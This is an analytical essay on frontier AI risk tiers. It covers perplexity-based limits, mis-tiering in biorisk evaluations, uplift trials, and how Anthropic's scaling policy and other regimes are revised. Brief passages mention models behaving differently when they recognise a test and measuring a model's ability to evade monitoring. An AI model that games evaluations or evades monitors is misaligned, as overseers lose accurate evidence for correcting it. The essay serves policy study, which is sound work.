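Separate tiers for separate dangers need a great many tests, and models keep outgrowing them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November for adding a general measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability, q, to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

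log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.77 and its perplexity 2.15. The model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

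Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Each limit would in effect be the boundary of a tier, set partly by perplexity, and better monitoring would be the safeguard required to cross it.

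Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. The company would let the limits loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power because it also reflects better training methods. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The advantage therefore matters already, since each of those models on its own would fall below California's threshold.

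### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

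| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but its figures look sound, since Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 142.67 and 147.06. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A tier based on perplexity alone would have treated them as equally dangerous.

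*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises Kaplan's other objections, which concern how companies would respond to the limit. A developer could evade it with almost no effort by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

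A cap might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capability scores of open-weight reasoning models at a given perplexity have risen 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Epoch AI puts the recent trend for the most capable models at 14 points a year. If the estimate applied to them, a cap would leave growth of about seven points a year. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would work harder on whatever it didn't restrict. Models held at a fixed perplexity would probably still cross dangerous thresholds, but later than they would without a cap.

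### Comparing scores between companies

Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total loss of 90, and a second splits the same passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.7, for a total loss of 91. The second model has a much lower loss per token but is slightly worse at predicting the passage.

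Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this if every company used the same test passages. Those passages would have to stay out of everyone's training data, so an independent body would probably need to hold them. Even then, perplexity would not always favour the more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

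Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also argues that AI's share of research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Measuring whether a model can evade its monitors is the best of these ideas, because it tests a safeguard directly. An overall capability score would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but it would still combine hacking and biology in a single number.

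Perplexity could help decide which models need testing first. Kaplan describes loss as giving a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Very low perplexity would therefore be a good reason to start a full set of tests, but high perplexity should never exempt a developer from them.

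## What happens when an AI model is put in the wrong tier?

A developer can run a full set of tests and still put a model in the wrong tier. If the tier is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and may discover the mistake only after an attack. If the tier is too high, the safeguards block biologists and security staff from using the model for legitimate work, and few people outside those fields notice.

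### How a dangerous model gets a low tier

Testers don't always test the model that people will use. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card, a report on how it had tested them. One trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. On a virology task, the finished models scored higher than versions with their safeguards removed, even though those versions should have shown the models at their most dangerous.

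Outside testers have similar trouble. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, was examining OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 when the agent apparently changed. It began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of searching the web and running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent scored below an older model, o3, on the questions it answered this way.

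A released model can also become too capable for its tier when someone gives it better tools. SecureBio found that ChatGPT Agent performed at about o3's level on biology tasks that didn't depend on searching. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

Some developers never test for a particular threat. Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in May 2025 the company ran no chemical tests itself and relied on British and American government institutes for them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight developers and found no published information on biological testing from four: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited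 only Anthropic with an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which has become more common, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### How a harmless model gets a high tier

Over-classification, where a model is put in too high a tier, usually starts with a high score on a test of knowledge. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. Nobody knew then whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Someone with expert answers can still lack the equipment, materials and practical skill.

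Many of the tests have also become too easy for new models. Expert virologists average 22.1% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 already scored higher than that when Anthropic released it under the looser ASL-2 safeguards. A test that every new model passes can't help anyone choose between tiers. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such benchmarks is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

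### The decision on Claude Opus 4

A model met Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic used two kinds of test on its Claude 4 models. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder and often involves human participants, and passing it shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out that it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but not well enough to confirm that it had.

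The most direct evidence was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (score divided by the control group's) |
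|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to count as a pass. That was sensible with groups this small. The control group's average of 25% had a reported margin of 13 points either way, and an average of 22% would have raised the uplift to 2.86. The threshold of 5 is harder to understand because, as Ho and Berg point out, five times 25% is 125%, which nobody could reach if the marks stop at 100%.

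The other evidence was mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17 (52%) |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | None; a written judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors that would stop many attackers |

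Every participant in the uplift trial also made at least one critical mistake, whether or not they used a model. On this evidence, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without determining that the model needed it, and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing the safeguards before it knew which model would need them, so it did not have to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without them.

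Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still considered the decision largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025. It put ChatGPT Agent in the High tier for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

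OpenAI had asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to each spend three to five hours with a version of the model without safeguards. The experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, mostly for people who already had laboratory experience. It also made errors of detail that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting.

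OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had been close to the High threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if none looked important alone. Suppose each of five releases gives novices 1.3 times as much help as the one before. The fifth then gives 3.7 times as much help as the model that preceded all five (1.3⁵). A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss this increase. Anthropic avoids the problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023.

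An OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). The security non-profit NTI praised the rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have later moved one of these models to a lower tier, so a precautionary rating may be less temporary than it sounds.

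### When is precaution justified?

Under the threshold rule, a developer should choose the stricter tier when the probability that the model belongs there, p, exceeds C / (e × L). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stricter safeguards cost $30 million a year, including the lost benefits to users, and that an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage. L then depends on how much a dangerous but loosely guarded model would raise the yearly chance of an attack:

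| Added chance of an attack each year | L | Threshold for p if safeguards prevent 60% of the loss | Threshold for p if they prevent 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 50% | Never worth it |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 5% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 0.5% | 5% |

If the safeguards work well and L is at least $1 billion, a 5% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. The mixed results for Claude Opus 4 make it hard to argue that the chance is much lower than that.

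The last column describes what happens when attackers can easily go elsewhere. Strict safeguards on one model prevent little if another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This was a weakness in May 2025. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had not yet put any model in its High tier for biology. When it did so in July, Anthropic's safeguards became more useful. Open models are a lasting version of the problem. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, many of them open, and could not rule out that most belonged in the lab's "yellow" zone for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release.

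Failing to rule out a danger doesn't by itself justify a stricter tier, because a poor test can't rule anything out. A developer that relied on that alone would eventually put every model in the top tier. Precaution makes most sense when the safeguards are narrow and the developer is running a better test that could reverse the decision. The ASL-3 safeguards were narrow, since their filters target extended help with weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic had also funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

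### What over-classification costs

ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic says the filters add a moderate amount of computing and may occasionally block legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no rate for these blocks.

Even a very accurate filter would mostly stop innocent people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10 million is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it received. Most of those blocks would fall on people who work with pathogens and toxins, though they might be a small nuisance if they were spread evenly over all users. The average rate of wrongful blocks would hide this difference, so developers should report the rate for biologists separately.

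Turning these researchers away does harm, because the time-saving that worried OpenAI's experts is just as useful to a graduate student working on a vaccine. If outside scientists can't study what a model does without its filters, over-classification can also delay the evidence that would correct it, as Schedule I did for cannabis. Anthropic reduces both problems by exempting some users from the blocking filters, but a student or a small foreign laboratory may find these exemptions hard to get.

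For security researchers, the clearest case is Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access, said that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. If Mythos caused the increase, everyone without access lacked a tool that could help them find many more serious flaws.

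Mythos may not have been much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI found a clearer improvement in exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do more than defenders. The restriction therefore probably harmed the excluded defenders less than the number of flaws suggests, while keeping the more dangerous ability away from attackers.

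### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best check on the 2025 decisions. It reports a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, run from June to August 2025, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

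Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The researchers pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

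These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most, so ASL-3 and High were probably stricter than those models needed, at least for novices working alone. The companies' decisions were still reasonable at the time, because the trial's results came out nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, and a developer can't wait that long to choose safeguards.

The result may already be out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a study of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory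 skills. They work for SecureBio, whose business is testing for this danger, but the warning is reasonable. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, even without AI.

Novices gained far more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which tested computer-based work. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and, with AI, outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Zhang also reports that the models often did better alone than when a novice directed them. Chan and colleagues suggest separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, so that future results are easier to compare.

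### How much uplift is too much?

More trials won't settle a model's tier unless people agree beforehand which results would change it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for lacking well-defined criteria and proposes some. Its criteria set a minimum and maximum level of experience for participants, limit scenarios to those aimed at 100 or more casualties, and include how reliably the model's instructions lead to a working weapon. With agreed criteria, two laboratories could test the same model and see whether their results match.

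The comparison group matters as much as the threshold. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new Beam model or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. It was designed to measure the extra risk of releasing one more model, which helps in deciding whether strict safeguards on Beam would prevent much harm. But if every developer compared its new model with the latest rival, each could truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total help available to attackers kept growing.

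### Who can check a developer's claim?

Developers know their models best, but Ho and Berg point out that developers also have a reason to test lightly, since a worrying result means more work and slower releases. With Mythos, many people instead suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. A month after the April announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some in the security industry thought the early fears looked overblown. But the absence of a wave of attacks was weak evidence of exaggeration, because access to the model was restricted and attackers did not have it.

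Epoch AI's review was a better test. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also explained part of the disagreement with sceptics, who had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos and had caused no catastrophe. Some of the sceptics' figures came from an early version of Mythos, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. Either problem can make an outside check wrong, so reviewers need to know exactly which version they are judging.

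The review relied on public evidence, some of it from Anthropic and its partners. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding, and the two results together make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the improvement.

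They don't show that restricting one model was enough. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had advanced so far that the debate no longer mattered. Western intelligence agencies had warned that week about AI's effect on cyberattacks, and Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be kept from malicious users. In terms of the threshold rule, Uren is arguing that e is falling.

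A model's ability to automate AI research is harder for an outsider to check. In May 2025 Anthropic had simple evidence that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, because every researcher it surveyed agreed that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Even then, both Claude 4 models had passed a programming test meant to rule out a lower level of autonomy, and the company stopped treating that test as valid. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the decision rested more on subjective judgement, including employees' impressions of the model, which an outsider can't rerun like a benchmark. METR could disagree with Anthropic about its July models only because the company had shared unpublished data.

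### Incident reports and audits

In some ways AI companies have better records than laboratories. The surveys of laboratory infections had no count of the people at risk, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can record and count conversations, so it could calculate how often people attempt something dangerous and how often the safeguards miss it. Nobody has such records for a model whose weights are public.

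The companies have no duty to share most of this. Canada's licensed laboratories must report exposures even when nobody falls ill. American state laws on AI require reports of critical safety incidents, which probably don't include a suspicious conversation that the developer stopped in time. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five such cases that Anthropic published voluntarily in September. In each, scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

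Five cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many it examined or missed. They do suggest that the trials have neglected the threat from trained scientists. These users were scientists, while Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold and the largest laboratory trial both concern people with little training.

Laboratory auditors can use physical standards. Any inspector with the right instrument could have repeated CDC's 1977 measurements of the airflow in its cabinets. But an auditor of an AI model has no agreed unit of uplift and may not be able to see the company's own criteria. Anthropic shares its full assessment with outside testers but withholds some of its weapons-related thresholds and results from the public. For nuclear risks, even Anthropic sees only high-level results, because the US government agency that runs those tests keeps the details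 secret.

That secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of where a model helps would also be useful to an attacker. But the secrecy means only a few organisations can find a mistake in a model's tier, and most of them depend on the developer for access.

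## Which way of revising tiers could keep pace with AI models?

A wrong tier does harm until somebody changes it. Correcting mistakes in the regimes for pathogens, chemicals and drugs took from months to decades, depending largely on who could propose a change and who had to agree. An AI company can rewrite its tiers in weeks because it needs nobody else's consent, but this also lets it loosen the rules that bind it.

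### Who changes the tiers, and how fast

| Regime | Who may propose a change | Who decides | Evidence needed | How long it took | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMBL | CDC and NIH, with expert contributors | CDC and NIH | Infection reports and expert judgement | Six editions from 1984 to 2020, about one every seven years | From set levels towards case-by-case assessment |
| NIH's recombinant DNA rules | Anyone, from 1979 | NIH's director, after a public committee meeting | Expert evidence about the risk | First revision after two and a half years, then four more by April 1982 | Looser |
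| US dual-use policy | White House, with advice from NSABB | White House | No set standard | 12 years to lengthen the list of agents, then 26 months to drop it | Stricter |
| Chemical weapons schedules | A member state | The members, by silence or by vote | The treaty's guidelines on toxicity, past use and commercial use | 20 months from proposal to effect for the Novichok entries | Stricter, except for small saxitoxin shipments |
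| Drug schedules | DEA, HHS or a petitioner | DEA or Congress | Eight statutory factors, including potential for abuse | 22 years to settle the first cannabis petition | Quickly stricter, slowly looser |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No set standard | Eight revisions in under three years | Mixed |
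| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | The company | The company | The company's judgement | Google DeepMind's third version came 16 months after its first; OpenAI's second is 20 months old | Mixed |

NIH's process was fast because anyone could propose a change and one official decided whether to make it. Only a member state could propose a change to the chemical schedules, and none did until seven months after the Salisbury attack.

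Whether controls tightened or loosened also depended on the procedure for changing them and on who used it. Many of the people who wanted NIH's rules changed were scientists who hoped to do more experiments, and the rules became looser. Drug law has an emergency procedure for tightening controls but none for loosening them, so controls that are too strict last longer than controls that are too lax.

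Twenty months would be far too slow for AI. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. At that rate, they would gain about 23 points in twenty months, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But letting companies revise their own tiers doesn't guarantee speed either. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 and is not known to have finished.

### Nine versions of one policy

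Anthropic has revised its tiers more often than any other body in the table. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, and no later version is known. The last column is a judgement of each change's effect, not the company's description.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, with a commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready | – |
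| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" now means safeguards, not models; a reasoned case replaces fixed tests; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; no set controls for future tiers; regular risk reports | Looser on future safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
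| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a reminder that the company may pause anyway | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can order outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; the company must disclose redactions | Mixed |

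Anthropic based version 2.0 on a year of trying to use the first policy. Once "ASL" referred only to safeguards, Anthropic could match them to a particular ability instead of a whole model. It dropped fixed tests because they could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

The same version corrected what Anthropic had come to see as over-classification. The first policy would have required ASL-3 for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the threshold it had first set, didn't need such strong safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. The correction took 13 months and needed no petition or hearing.

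Version 2.1 dropped a promise to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in groups that match the levels. Version 3.0 went further and stopped prescribing controls for future tiers, which the company now considered "overly rigid".

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and better models were available before longer laboratory studies produced results. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

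Anthropic had also expected governments to be helping by the time models reached the higher levels, but they had moved slowly. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for those levels. For example, RAND's security level 5, which should stop the most capable state hackers even when the theft is a top priority for them, is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

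The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a good argument for separating the assessment of danger from the decision about what to do, but it is also an admission that the company might not have applied its own thresholds honestly.

### A weaker policy or a more honest one?

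Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive on closer reading. The old commitment was never absolute, since a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and its new risk reports cover some models that only its staff can use. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

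They also listed what the policy had lost. RAND's security level 4 went from a commitment to a recommendation for the industry. The old policy started with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors lagged, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds without explanation. Many people had believed the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may treat the rewrite as permission to weaken theirs.

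The dates of the revisions support a harsher reading, because Anthropic has repeatedly changed a rule at about the time it began to matter:

- In 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. One set of tests was three days late, and another was not designed to leave the required sixfold margin for growth in the models. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests and removed the fixed margin.
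- Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month in which the company first applied it.
- On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.
- Version 3.4 narrowed the new threshold in July, a month before the company reported whether its models had reached it.

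Each change has a reasonable explanation. Rushed tests are worse than slightly later ones, and Anthropic had no reliable way to calculate the sixfold margin. It excluded more insiders from ASL-3 because it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft by staff to lead to misuse by large numbers of people. It had already published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, although the model had not officially crossed the old research threshold. July's narrower threshold did not protect the company for long, because in November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

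The timing isn't surprising either, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. But an outsider can't tell whether the company has found a real flaw in a rule or is making an excuse for weakening it. In the policy, the company promises to try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap simply because it can't achieve them, but it makes no such promise about the policy itself.

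Later events partly address the worry about pausing. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models without being required to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company can therefore act cautiously without a binding commitment, but it can also stop being cautious whenever it likes. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to hold back a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can answer that yet, because Anthropic has been a public company for only a few weeks.

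### Scheduled reviews

A fixed date stops officials from putting off a review indefinitely. If faults appear at random times, the average delay before the next review is half the interval between reviews. That is two years under the July 2026 research policy, which has a review every four years, and three months with a review every six months.

Reviews can also be too frequent. Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, partly because the shorter interval left its staff too little time to improve the tests. A review ensures that somebody looks at the tiers, but not that anything changes. Reviews are useful for catching faults that nobody has reported, but they would have been too slow for Astra, which OpenAI released less than a month after its first warning.

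### An expert board with power to decide

NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA is the best precedent, because it discussed proposals in public and the NIH director could then act on them. NSABB and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had plenty of expertise but could only advise, and the tiers did not change until governments acted.

A board for AI would need access to the developers' unpublished data, as METR had. It would also need members who know frontier models well without profiting from them, but many people with that knowledge work for the developers. Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers would be a reasonable starting point. They exclude organisations and people with a financial interest in the company, and reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers.

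The Long-Term Benefit Trust is not independent enough for this job. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the company's share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### Automatic triggers

A serious breach or an escape from a test environment could move an AI model into a stricter tier at once, before anyone has agreed on the cause. The 2026 research policy has a similar rule for experiments with unexpected dangerous results. A deadline for revising the tiers would have been useful after both the Salisbury and Hugging Face incidents.

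Incident triggers have two serious faults. They cannot prevent a first catastrophe, so they need to cover near misses and worrying test results as well as actual harm. They also give developers a reason not to report incidents. Penalties for concealment would help, as would making the stricter tier temporary. But an expiry date works only if someone gathers evidence before it arrives. Congress kept renewing the emergency order on fentanyl-related substances for seven years before making the controls permanent.

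A trigger need not depend on harm. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Observers can tell when a model is finished much more easily than when it crosses a capability threshold, so this kind of trigger avoids many of the arguments that caused problems for Anthropic's policy. Its weakness is that it treats harmless and dangerous new models the same way.

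### A broad rule behind a list

The chemical weapons treaty's general ban still applies when its schedules are out of date. An AI law could similarly impose a general duty not to develop or release a model that makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. It could also include a list of thresholds and required tests that an agency can update without new legislation.

Anthropic's current policy already recommends the general part, a strong argument for safety, to the industry. The company hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. Until then, a list would give developers something definite to comply with.

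Numbers written into a statute are the hardest part of such a list to keep current. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. He has a good point, because a start-up that uses 10²⁴ operations today and triples its computing power every year would cross the threshold in a little over two years, even if the leading models were by then far ahead of it. Better training methods cause the opposite error by letting dangerous models stay below the threshold. An agency with the power to change the threshold could correct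 both errors.

The best design would combine these methods. The law would set the broad duty, and an expert agency would keep the list and review it every six months. A developer could tighten its own safeguards at any time, and they would tighten automatically for a limited period after a serious incident. Loosening a legal minimum would require public notice and then the agency's approval. The agency would have to decide by a deadline, so that a mistaken tier could not last as long as the one for cannabis.

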